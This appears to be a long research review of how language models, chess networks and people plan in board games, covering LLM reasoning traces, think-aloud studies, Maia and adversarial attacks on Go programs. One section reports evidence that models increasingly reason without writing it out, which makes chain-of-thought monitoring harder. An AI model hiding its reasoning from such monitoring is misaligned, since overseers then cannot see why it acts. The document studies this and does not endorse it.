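In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Sixing Chen and colleagues had 27 language models play a four-in-a-row tournament. Before each move, the model received the rules and the board as a line of text. Many companies release only summaries of their models' reasoning, so the researchers analysed the 14 entrants whose full reasoning traces (the text a model writes before its answer) they could read. These included DeepSeek-R1, several Qwen3 models and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, which entered twice, with medium and with high reasoning effort. The 14 entrants produced 9,696 traces in 1,092 games.

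Another language model, GPT-5, acted as judge and turned each trace into a search tree. Suppose a player writes that it could take square X, that the opponent might then take Y or Z, and that it could also take W. The tree then has X and W at ply 1, with Y and Z below X at ply 2. The judge's instructions were to include only moves that the text names. A simpler program that collected every square in a trace found about 18, but a person found only about six that the player was considering as moves. The trace mentioned most of the others to describe pieces already on the board.

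To check the judge, a person drew the trees for 140 traces. The judge's deepest branch was the same length as the person's in 98.6% of cases, and the whole tree was identical in 75%. A typical mismatch involved a single move. The judge missed more moves at ply 4 than at ply 1, but it also added about as many as it missed, so its trees were not systematically too shallow.

These 140 hand-drawn trees contain 800 candidate first moves but only 186 replies by the opponent. Even if each reply belonged to a different candidate, the players considered no reply to more than three quarters of these candidates.

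### Spoken and written depth

The average length of the deepest written branch ranged from 1.00 to 3.48 plies across the 14 entrants, with a mean of 1.78. Van Opheusden and colleagues inferred four to six plies for people from recorded moves, not from words.

People have also thought aloud while playing the same game, which allows a closer comparison. *Studying Human Planning with the “Think-Aloud” Method*, by Li, Lin and Ma, describes an early stage of a study with 34 participants. Each person played computer opponents for about 25 minutes, then solved ten puzzles while saying everything that came to mind. Each puzzle had a single best move, which led to a forced win. Participants could think for as long as they liked, but then had five seconds to move. For the first nine people whose words they had coded, Li and colleagues averaged the depth of the deepest spoken line across the ten puzzles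 and compared it with the planning depth of the human model fitted to the same people's games.

| Players | Source of the depth | Average depth |
|---|---|---|
| 14 language model entrants | Deepest written branch | 1.8 plies |
| 9 people | Deepest spoken line | 2.6 plies |
| The same 9 people | Human model fitted to their games | 8.0 plies |

The search that people put into words went only about 0.8 ply deeper than the language models' search. Using the fitted depth for the same people instead would widen the gap to more than six plies, so most of the apparent difference between humans and language models depends on how researchers measure the humans. The remaining 0.8 ply may not reflect a real difference, because the people were solving puzzles that demand long calculation while the language models were playing ordinary games.

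The puzzle results suggest that the fitted depth is too high. Participants solved 1.79 of the ten puzzles on average, and nobody solved more than five. The wins took three to five moves. If these are the player's own moves, as in chess puzzles, the shortest solution takes five plies and most take seven. People who regularly looked eight plies ahead should have solved more puzzles, although looking far ahead along the wrong line doesn't help. A spoken depth of 2.6 plies fits the low score better.

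Li and colleagues also found no relation between fitted depth and playing strength. The correlation was −0.007 among the 28 people whose games they had fitted, whereas van Opheusden and colleagues found 0.62. If the true correlation were 0.62, a sample of 28 would almost never give a result near zero, so the two studies probably differed in some way that matters. For example, Li and colleagues' participants may have been more alike in strength, or the fits to such short play may have been noisier. Among the nine people, spoken and fitted depths had a correlation of 0.45, but the group is too small for this to show a relation. Li and colleagues planned to test whether people who describe deeper lines play better, but had not yet done so.

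In the language models, breadth mattered more than depth. Chen and colleagues predicted each entrant's win rate from the average number of first moves it considered and its average search depth. Breadth had a clear positive weight (0.075), and depth had a weight close to zero (−0.015). Entrants that considered more moves also tended to look deeper, so a regression on 14 entrants can't separate the two effects very reliably. GPT-OSS-120B allows a cleaner comparison because the same network ran at two effort levels, and it wrote larger trees and won more often at high effort than at medium. But the extra effort may also have improved things outside the written tree, such as how carefully the model read the board.

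Gobet's chess players showed the opposite pattern, with masters considering about half as many first moves as class A players. Both results make sense if considering more moves compensates for weak first ideas. A master who usually thinks of the best move at once loses little by ignoring the others.

A fairer comparison of people and language models would give both the same positions and have the same judge assess their words. Existing studies have done parts of this. *Scaling up the think-aloud method* (2025) used language models to turn nearly 5,000 spoken solutions of an arithmetic game into search graphs, almost as reliably as human coders. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) collected spoken thoughts from 64 people and the available reasoning records of language models in the same 25 ARC-AGI-3 games, but kept only the successful human attempts.

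Speech would create a new problem because people looking at a board say things like "if I go here, he blocks there", and the judge in Chen and colleagues' study ignores any move whose square the text doesn't identify. The human trees would be too small unless researchers used video to work out which squares people meant.

### Which part of the tree explains the move

A player may write down a line without using it. To find out which parts of the tree influenced the choice, Chen and colleagues scored positions with a version of the human model's value function, fitted to each language model's moves. They then compared four rules for turning those scores into a choice:

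- The full-tree rule scores the positions at the ends of the written lines and passes the values up by minimax backup.
- The myopic rule scores the position right after each candidate move and ignores everything deeper.
- The discounted rule mixes the score of each position with the value of what follows it.
- The no-tree rule ignores the trace and scores every legal move, including moves that the player never mentioned.

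The discounted rule gives a position s the value

V(s) = (1 − γ) × h(s) + γ × max V(s′)

where h(s) is the value function's score and s′ stands for the positions that the trace considers next. When the opponent is to move, the minimum replaces the maximum. At the end of a written line, V(s) is simply h(s). If γ is 0, this is the myopic rule, and if γ is 1, it is the full-tree rule. (This γ has nothing to do with the stopping probability in the human model, which has the same symbol.)

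In the two-move tree, move A scores 2.3 before White replies and 0.3 after White's best reply, while B scores 1.8. The discounted rule gives A a value of 2.3 − 2γ, so it ranks B higher only if γ is above 0.25. Each rule assigns every candidate move a probability proportional to e<sup>V</sup>, where V is the value the rule gives that move. A's probability is 62% under the myopic rule and 18% under the full-tree rule. If a language model wrote out this tree and then played A, that would be evidence for the myopic rule.

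The myopic rule predicted moves better than the full-tree rule for all 13 entrants with enough usable traces. On turns where the two rules predicted different moves and one was right, the myopic rule was right 1,236 times and the full-tree rule 512 times. The best γ was close to zero for every entrant. To test the fitting procedure, Chen and colleagues generated artificial moves from each rule. The procedure identified the correct rule for 12 of the 13 entrants, and the exception had the fewest turns.

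The traces still contained useful information, because the myopic rule beat the no-tree rule. Its advantage was largest for entrants that considered few moves. If a player writes about only two or three squares, knowing those squares is almost enough to predict the move. Much of the decision therefore happens when the player thinks of candidates.

Collins and colleagues had found that a one-ply model also best predicts people's moves the first time they play a game. In this respect, the language models resembled human beginners more than practised players.

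The result depends a little on the value function. Features chosen to describe people might misjudge the deeper positions and so make the full-tree rule look worse than it is. Chen and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with 14 general features, which count each side's pieces in every line of four squares, plus closeness to the centre. The myopic rule still did better for every entrant on their main measure, but γ was no longer near zero for three of them, at 0.21 for GPT-OSS-120B at high effort, 0.23 for DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking and 0.44 for GPT-OSS-120B at medium effort. In the two-move tree, a γ of 0.44 changes the choice from A to B.

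### Deleting part of the reasoning

Fitted rules show which parts of a trace correlate with the choice, but not whether the trace causes it. Chen and colleagues tested for causation in three of the language models. They had Claude Opus 4.7 label each paragraph of a trace by the candidate move it discussed and the plies it mentioned. They then deleted some paragraphs and had the model being tested answer again from what remained, with too little space to reason afresh.

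| Paragraphs missing from the trace | Turns in which the move changed |
|---|---|
| Final decision | 0% to 2% |
| Final decision and the largest branch the player did not choose | 0% to 1% |
| Final decision and the chosen branch | 32% to 60% |
| As above, but with paragraphs naming only first moves restored | 3% to 5% |
| As above, but with paragraphs naming only the opponent's replies also restored | 2% to 4% |

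The discussion of the chosen move clearly affects the decision. Restoring the paragraphs about ply 1 recovered almost all of that effect, and restoring those about the opponent's replies added very little.

Yet even without the chosen branch, the three language models repeated their original move in 40% to 68% of turns. They still had the opening paragraphs, in which a player reads the board and looks for threats, and may have found the move again from those. They may also have chosen it from the board alone, without needing the written discussion.

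### Did the language models ignore what they found?

Chen and colleagues conclude that language models write out deep look-ahead but do not act on it. The deletion experiment supports only the weaker claim that the models don't need to reread the deeper lines when they choose. For example, a trace might follow a line for five plies and end with "so this square wins by force". Because that verdict names only the first move, the researchers would restore it together with the paragraphs about ply 1. The model could then choose correctly by reading a verdict that came from the deeper search. Deleting such verdicts as well would test this, as would changing a deep line so that it ends badly and letting the model write a new verdict.

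The comparison of rules does not depend on how the experimenters edited the traces, but minimax backup may suit such thin trees badly. If a player writes about only one of White's replies to A, the one worth 4.8, the full-tree rule values A at 4.8, although the player may have dismissed the other replies without mentioning them. The rule may also compare a move followed for three plies with one followed for a single ply. A player could use its look-ahead more selectively, for example by rejecting a move only when a line ends in a clear loss. None of the four rules describes this behavior, and it could account for some of the 512 turns on which only the full-tree rule was right.

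The myopic rule also takes some account of the opponent's reply. The fitted setting that best predicted an entrant's win rate was C, the extra weight on the threats of the player about to move, who is the opponent once the language model has made its own move. Entrants that gave the opponent's threats more weight won more often. An entrant with a high C would avoid leaving an open three-in-a-row even if it never wrote that White could complete it.

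Ignoring deep lines may be sensible. Chen and colleagues suggest that a language model's picture of the board may become less reliable with each imagined move, so relying on distant positions would do more harm than good. They also suggest that transformers may be bad at passing values up a tree that is spread over a long text, or that the models may have learned rules of thumb instead of minimax.

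Language models sometimes misdescribe the board in their written reasoning. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) examined models trained on a game with a 3-by-3 board. In one position with a single O and six empty squares, the model wrote in its reasoning trace that there were two O's and one empty square, but it still chose an optimal move. The paper regards this as a sign that the model reacts to features of the prompt without searching, and recommends looking inside the network to settle the question.

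Another example from the same paper is weaker evidence than it seems. The trace contains a conditional plan for Player 2 and a false description of the board, and the move is again optimal. But if the game follows the rules of tic-tac-toe and Player 2 has the O's, as the number of pieces implies, X can win on either of the two remaining squares. Player 2 then loses whichever square it takes, so both moves count as optimal.

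The evidence from four-in-a-row is also narrow. All 14 entrants are models from around 2025, and two of the entries are the same network. The deletion experiment covered only three models. Four-in-a-row is also just one game, played on a small board where a player can do well by evaluating the next position accurately. In a game where tempting moves often fail several plies later, language models might benefit from using the lines they write.

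### Language models that learn to search

Some explanations for myopic choices predict that training could change such choices, and board games provide evidence that it can. Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024), in *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, trained a transformer with 2.7 billion parameters on text records of games of chess, chess with a shuffled starting position, Connect Four and Hex. The model can list the legal moves in a position, estimate the chance of winning after each one and write out the position that follows.

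Schultz and colleagues first had an ordinary program run a Monte Carlo tree search, with the language model supplying the moves, positions and values. The system's estimated chess rating rose from 2923 without search to 2988 with 100 simulations per move and 3209 with 2,000. They describe their smaller searches, which consider about 100 to 1,000 moves per decision, as comparable to those of human players. No player in Gobet's experiment mentioned more than 177 positions, so only the bottom of that range resembles what people say aloud.

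They then trained the model to do the search itself by writing a tree in a single answer. It follows its few best moves, evaluates the resulting positions and passes the values back by minimax. Its training examples were trees up to three levels deep, with evaluations from programs such as Stockfish. In a test on 5,980 positions, the model produced a tree of the requested shape 99.6% of the time, and its rating rose as the trees became broader and deeper. In one example, the model initially favoured a move that did not win, but switched to the only winning move after following its top three moves one step further.

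The largest trees in the chess matches were two levels deep and four moves wide. Schultz and colleagues count the model's immediate ratings as depth zero, but rating a move already means judging the position one ply ahead, so two levels correspond to about three plies.

This result makes it less likely that transformers cannot pass values up a written tree, at least when the tree is small. But Schultz and colleagues did not delete branches or fit a myopic rule, so their evidence that the deeper lines matter is the gain in strength and the occasional change of move. Their model also learned only from game data and can't hold a conversation. General language models have usually not been trained on text in which minimax determined the correct continuation.

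Training can also affect how closely a model's written reasoning matches its moves. Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026), in *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, taught chess to a language model with 7 billion parameters, first with examples and then with reinforcement learning, which rewards good results. When the examples showed only the best move, the model played well but its reasoning was inconsistent with the moves it chose. It played about as well after training on examples with sequences of several moves, and its reasoning was then consistent with its moves. A model's playing strength therefore doesn't show whether its written reasoning explains its choices.

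### Search that never reaches the page

A person's spoken protocol gives at least a lower bound on their search, but a language model's written trace gives neither a lower nor an upper bound. Chen and colleagues' results suggest that a trace may contain lines that the model did not use, and the model may also have calculated something that it did not write. *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games* (2025), which used a language model to code whether reasoning traces about games contain explicit simulation, also notes that models may evaluate games in ways the text does not show.

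Unwritten reasoning is becoming a larger problem. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible working. Researchers measure this ability by the time that people need for questions a model can answer without writing any reasoning. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* put this at about three minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, with half the answers correct, and found that the time had doubled roughly every year since 2019. (CoT stands for chain of thought, another name for written reasoning.)

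*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* gives this newer OpenAI model a much longer time horizon without written reasoning, roughly 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate is imprecise because the model solved so much of the test set. According to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026), OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models, and that this was not intentional.

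These tests cover subjects such as mathematics and coding, so they are only indirect evidence about board games. But participants in van Opheusden and colleagues' timed experiment had at most 20 seconds for each move in four-in-a-row. A language model that can do tasks that take people several minutes, without writing out its reasoning, could plausibly do all its look-ahead in this game the same way. If it then wrote one sentence about the square it had chosen, Chen and colleagues' method would score its planning depth as one ply.

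Researchers could estimate how much search the traces miss by having each language model play the same positions with and without written reasoning. If the moves were equally good and mostly the same, the trace would be a poor measure of the model's planning. For models with open weights, researchers could then look for planning without any written output by applying the tests that found later moves in Leela's activations, such as swapping activations between two positions.

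## Comparing an agent's moves and mistakes with those of human players

Every player leaves a record of moves, even a chess network that runs no search or a language model that writes out no reasoning. The simplest way to compare an agent with people is therefore to measure its move-matching accuracy, the share of recorded positions in which it chooses the move that a person played.

### What limits the score

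*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) introduced the standard test of how well a model predicts human chess moves. The test uses 10,000 Lichess games from each of nine rating bands between 1100 and 1900, with both players in the same band. It excludes the first ten plies, which players often know by heart, and moves made with under 30 seconds left, leaving about 500,000 positions per band. For each position, it checks whether the one move the model picks matches the human player's.

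No model can predict human moves with 100% accuracy, because people with the same rating play different moves in the same position. Suppose 100 such players reach a position and 45 play move A, 35 play B and 20 play C. A model does best by always predicting A, and it will be right 45% of the time.

The ceiling on prediction accuracy rises if the model is given more information about the players. Suppose 50 of the 100 players had been attacking in the previous moves, and 35 of them play A, while 25 of the other 50 play B. A model given the previous moves can predict A for the first group and B for the second, and it will be right 60% of the time. Few chess positions after the opening occur often enough to count players' choices this way, so the true ceiling is unknown.

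A model that always plays the most common move also makes fewer mistakes than the people it imitates. If 60% of players find the right move in every position and 40% blunder, the best predictor never blunders. An agent meant to reproduce human mistakes should instead pick moves at random in proportion to its predicted probabilities, and researchers should test those probabilities as well as the top choice. One measure is perplexity,

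perplexity = exp(−average of log p)

where p is the probability that the model gave to the move the person played. A perplexity of 4 means that the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among four equally likely moves.

### From Maia to Maia-3

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg first tested how often ordinary chess programs chose the same moves as human players. Stockfish matched 33% to 41% of human moves, depending on how deeply it was allowed to search, and the strongest version of Leela matched 46%. Chess websites often weaken a program by limiting its search, but this did not make Stockfish play like weaker people. Every version of Stockfish matched strong players better than weak ones, and the deepest-searching versions best predicted the moves of players at almost every level.

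Maia consists of nine chess networks, one per rating band, each trained on 12 million human games. The networks choose moves without search. Each was best at predicting the moves of players near the level it had learned from, with peak accuracies between 50.8% and 52.9%.

Because the nine networks learned separately, the network for one level might predict the right move in a position, the next a blunder, and the one after that the right move again. *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao et al., 2024) replaced them with a single network that receives the position and both players' ratings. The probability it gave the correct move rose steadily with the player's rating in 27% of positions, compared with 1% for the original networks. Its perplexity was 4.07, compared with 4.67 for the best of the original networks.

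The table shows how often each program matched human moves on the same set of positions.

| Model | Players rated up to 1600 | 1600 to 2000 | Over 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, depth 15 | 36.9% | 39.8% | 44.6% |
| Leela, strongest version tested | 40.0% | 44.3% | 47.8% |
| Maia for 1100-rated players | 51.5% | 49.1% | 45.9% |
| Maia for 1900-rated players | 48.5% | 52.3% | 53.2% |
| Maia-2 | 51.7% | 54.2% | 53.9% |

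Tang and colleagues call the last group "Master", but these are Lichess ratings, which come from a different pool than the ratings used to award chess titles. About a tenth of Lichess players were rated above 2000 in 2020.

Maia-3 is the human-imitating version of the Chessformer network. On 884,049 positions from blitz games, Monroe and colleagues report an accuracy of 57.1%, compared with 52.0% for Maia-2 and 51.6% for the original Maia. Maia-2's average in the table is about 53%, so the same model scores differently on different test sets, and a gain of a point or two between papers may not reflect a better model.

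Progress in predicting human moves is uneven across skill levels. At low and intermediate ratings, accuracy seems to level off at around 50%. Monroe and colleagues think that such play is simple enough to model but too inconsistent to predict more accurately. Strong players are more consistent, but the reasons for their moves are subtler, so a better network still improves predictions. Maia-3 beat the best earlier network without search by up to five percentage points for very strong players, though its accuracy falls above a rating of about 2600. Knowing the previous seven positions helped most with weak players. It raised the accuracy of a small version from 54.0% to 55.4%, and going back 31 positions brought no further gain.

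### Matching moves without matching planning

The best predictors of human chess moves do not search, although people look ahead when they play. Adding a small tree search to the original Maia lowered its accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points. The network learned from moves that people chose after thinking, so its policy already reflects their calculation, and a search that works differently leads it away from their choices. But search does not always lower accuracy. Monroe and colleagues list an earlier model, Allie, as matching 55.7% of human moves without search and 55.9% with it.

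Move-matching is a poor measure of planning depth. Stockfish matched 39.1% of moves by players rated 1900 when it looked one ply ahead, 35.4% at five plies and 41.1% at fifteen. If matching measured planning depth, these players would resemble a one-ply player more than a five-ply player, and a fifteen-ply player more than either.

Easy positions inflate the agreement too. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found that both Maia and Leela matched more moves when the best move was much better than the second best, as when a player recaptures a piece. Players who plan in different ways will agree in such positions. The judges who struggled to tell the four-in-a-row model from people had a similar problem, since most reasonable moves look human. A more useful score would count only positions where a shallow and a deep search choose different moves.

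### What happens inside Maia-2 at a low rating

Maia-2 often blunders when given a low rating as input, in positions where it would find the best move at a high rating. Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Dumb*, asked whether the low rating removes information from the network's activations or changes how the network uses it. They collected more than a million positions in which the predicted move is a blunder at the lowest rating, changes to the best move at a higher rating, and remains the best move at all ratings above that. For each position, they kept the network's weights fixed and varied only the rating.

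The researchers wrote rules to determine whether each of 172 concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece, is present on a board. They then trained linear probes to predict the results from the network's activations. The probes were right about 96% of the time. For the average concept, accuracy varied by about 0.6 percentage points across the eleven rating settings, and probes trained at one setting worked at the others. When the network fails to respond to a threat at a low rating setting, probes can still detect the threat in its activations.

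They next retrained only the final layer, which turns the activations into move probabilities and holds 8.2% of the network's parameters. They trained a separate version for each of 71 concepts, with the best move as the target. In new positions at the lowest ratings, the share of best moves rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. Training the layer only on activations from the highest setting still gave 80.0%, so the improvement didn't depend on practice with the low-rating activations. A layer trained for one concept did not help with the others and usually made the results worse, so the retraining had not improved play in general.

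In a separate experiment, Jiao and colleagues strengthened activations associated with the relevant concept and left the final layer alone. The share of best moves rose to 42.7%, compared with 16.3% when they strengthened random activations.

Part of this result is unsurprising given Maia-2's design. The first stage of the network processes the board without the rating, which enters only in the two blocks that follow. A concept could disappear at low ratings only if those blocks removed information the first stage had extracted. The 172 concepts are also facts about the current board. Tang and colleagues had probed Maia-2 for Stockfish's overall evaluation, which is closer to a judgement, and the probe's accuracy rose with the rating. Jiao and colleagues did not test concepts that depend on looking several moves ahead, which they name as the next step.

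Maia-2 can make the same mistakes as human players for a different reason. In the eye-tracking experiment on four-in-a-row, people who missed a strong move had often never looked at the square. Maia-2 at a low rating makes the kind of mistake a weak player makes, even though its activations represent the threat it overlooks. Researchers who used it to study why beginners blunder would see realistic mistakes but probably infer the wrong cause.

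### Short forced wins that strong agents miss

Agents that learn from their own games make mistakes of a different kind. The eight best four-in-a-row agents that Lin et al. trained were on average 90 Elo points stronger than the best human player in their comparison, which corresponds to an expected score of about 63%. That player was probably far from the limit of human ability, since the game has no masters.

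The researchers then collected 92 puzzle positions in which the player to move can force a win within five moves by making one threat after another. A player with three in a row and an open fourth square threatens to win, so the opponent has to block. If the threat also builds part of another line, the player can keep making threats until there are two at once and the opponent can block only one.

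Neither the first version of the study nor Lin's 2025 thesis explains why the reported failure rate rose from 45% to 93%. According to the thesis, adding the human heuristics corrected 15% of the errors. That would raise the share of solved puzzles from 7% to about 21%, a real gain that still leaves most puzzles unsolved.

People also find such puzzles hard. In the think-aloud study by Li, Lin and Ma, participants who had played for about 25 minutes solved 18% of ten similar puzzles. The agents were either three times as successful as these novices or less than half as successful, depending on the version of the agent study. The two sets of puzzles may also differ in difficulty. The agents' failure rate shows that winning games and finding forced wins are different skills, but it does not show that people are better at finding forced wins. Testing that would require people and agents to attempt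 the same puzzles.

#### Which part of the agent fails

A win in five moves takes nine plies, but the opponent's replies are forced, so only the player's own choices multiply the number of lines. With 20 candidates at each of the player's five turns there are 20<sup>5</sup> = 3.2 million lines, and with three candidates there are 243. A small search can find the win only if the policy favours threatening moves or the value estimates quickly reward them.

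The evidence suggests that the agent's mistakes come from its network. Lin et al. probed the network for the human model's patterns and found three-in-a-row both in a middle layer and in the part that produces the value estimate, but they did not find two-in-a-row. A winning sequence usually starts by turning pairs into threes, so a network with no measure of useful pairs has little basis for preferring the first move of the sequence. In some failed puzzles, the agent blocked its opponent's pieces instead of building its own threats. The agent solved more puzzles when the researchers added heuristics that included both kinds of two-in-a-row.

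This explanation is plausible but untested, since a probe can miss a pattern that the network stores in another form. Two easy experiments would narrow down the cause. If the agent solved most of the puzzles with ten times as many searches, the search budget would be the main limit. If it did not, researchers could record how much probability the policy gives to the winning move, and add the human heuristics to the policy and the value estimate separately.

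Similar gaps appear in games where researchers know the perfect moves. Besides the shortfall in Connect Four, *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* found that self-taught agents played strongly but not perfectly in Chomp, a game where both players always have the same moves available.

### A losing strategy that beats Go programs

The most striking mistakes of this kind come from Go, where programs have been far stronger than people for years. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an attacking program against a fixed copy of KataGo, a strong open-source AlphaZero-style program. The attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo running at superhuman settings, although human amateurs could easily beat the attacker.

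The attacker's main strategy is to lead KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones, which the attacker then surrounds. KataGo keeps evaluating the ring as safe until it is too late to save it, while a good human player watching the game can see the danger much earlier. Human experts understood the trick well enough to use it without a computer's help, and it also worked against other strong Go programs.

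Attempts to repair the weakness have had limited success. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defenses in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*: training on positions that people had constructed to show the problem, repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and replacing the network with one of a different design. Some of these stopped known attacks, but none withstood a new attacker trained against the repaired program. Most of the new attacks that worked reliably were variations on the ring.

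Comparing KataGo with people isn't quite fair, because the attacker could practise against an identical opponent that never changed, and no human player has faced that. If an attacker could play millions of games against a copy of a grandmaster, it might well find habits to exploit. But a person who lost a ring of stones once would watch for it in the next game, whereas the fixed copy of KataGo will make the same mistake again.

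Chess programs can misjudge positions that human players understand. In a position that the Penrose Institute published in 2017, White has only a king and pawns against a queen, two rooks, three bishops and pawns. The queen and rooks are stuck behind the pawns and all three bishops move on dark squares, so White can draw by keeping the king on light squares. Engines rated the position as winning for Black because Black has far more material at every depth of search and the 50-move rule allows a draw only after 100 plies. In *Diversifying AI*, Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023) found that a group of AlphaZero versions trained to play differently solved twice as many challenging puzzles as AlphaZero alone, including Penrose's positions. So at least part of the failure came from how one network had learned to play, not from a limit on all programs of this type.

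### How the choice of positions changes the result

Tests on ordinary positions can miss these weaknesses completely. If an agent misjudges one position in a thousand, a random sample of 500 positions has about a 61% chance of including none of them. The agent's value quality and move-matching accuracy would then look excellent.

Accuracy on selected positions doesn't measure how often an agent goes wrong in a normal game, and it can make mistakes look more common than they are. Without search, the strongest network that Monroe and colleagues tested solved 93.5% of 10,000 chess puzzles when it chose moves by its policy and 97.2% when it chose them by its value estimates. The four-in-a-row agents solved 7% of Lin's puzzles. If 2% of the positions in ordinary games contained a forced win of the type in those puzzles, an agent that missed 93% of them would make this mistake in about 1.9% of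 positions. Similarly, *Playing Dumb* selected only positions with a blunder at the lowest rating, so the 14.4% is not Maia-2's general accuracy for weak players.

Weighting failures by how common the positions are makes sense when the opponent plays normally. It doesn't work for the ring in Go, which almost never appears by accident, because an opponent who knows the trick can aim for it in every game. A study should therefore specify the opponents before calling a weakness rare.

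How researchers choose positions matters as much as how many they choose. If they show people only positions that an agent got wrong, the people will almost certainly do better, because the agent failed all of them. Using only positions that people got wrong would favor the agent in the same way. Researchers can avoid this by choosing positions without regard to anyone's answers. For example, they can take every position with a forced win in three to five moves from a set of games and give them all to both sides. They can also count how often an agent and a person choose the same wrong move, and compare this with how often two people of similar strength do.
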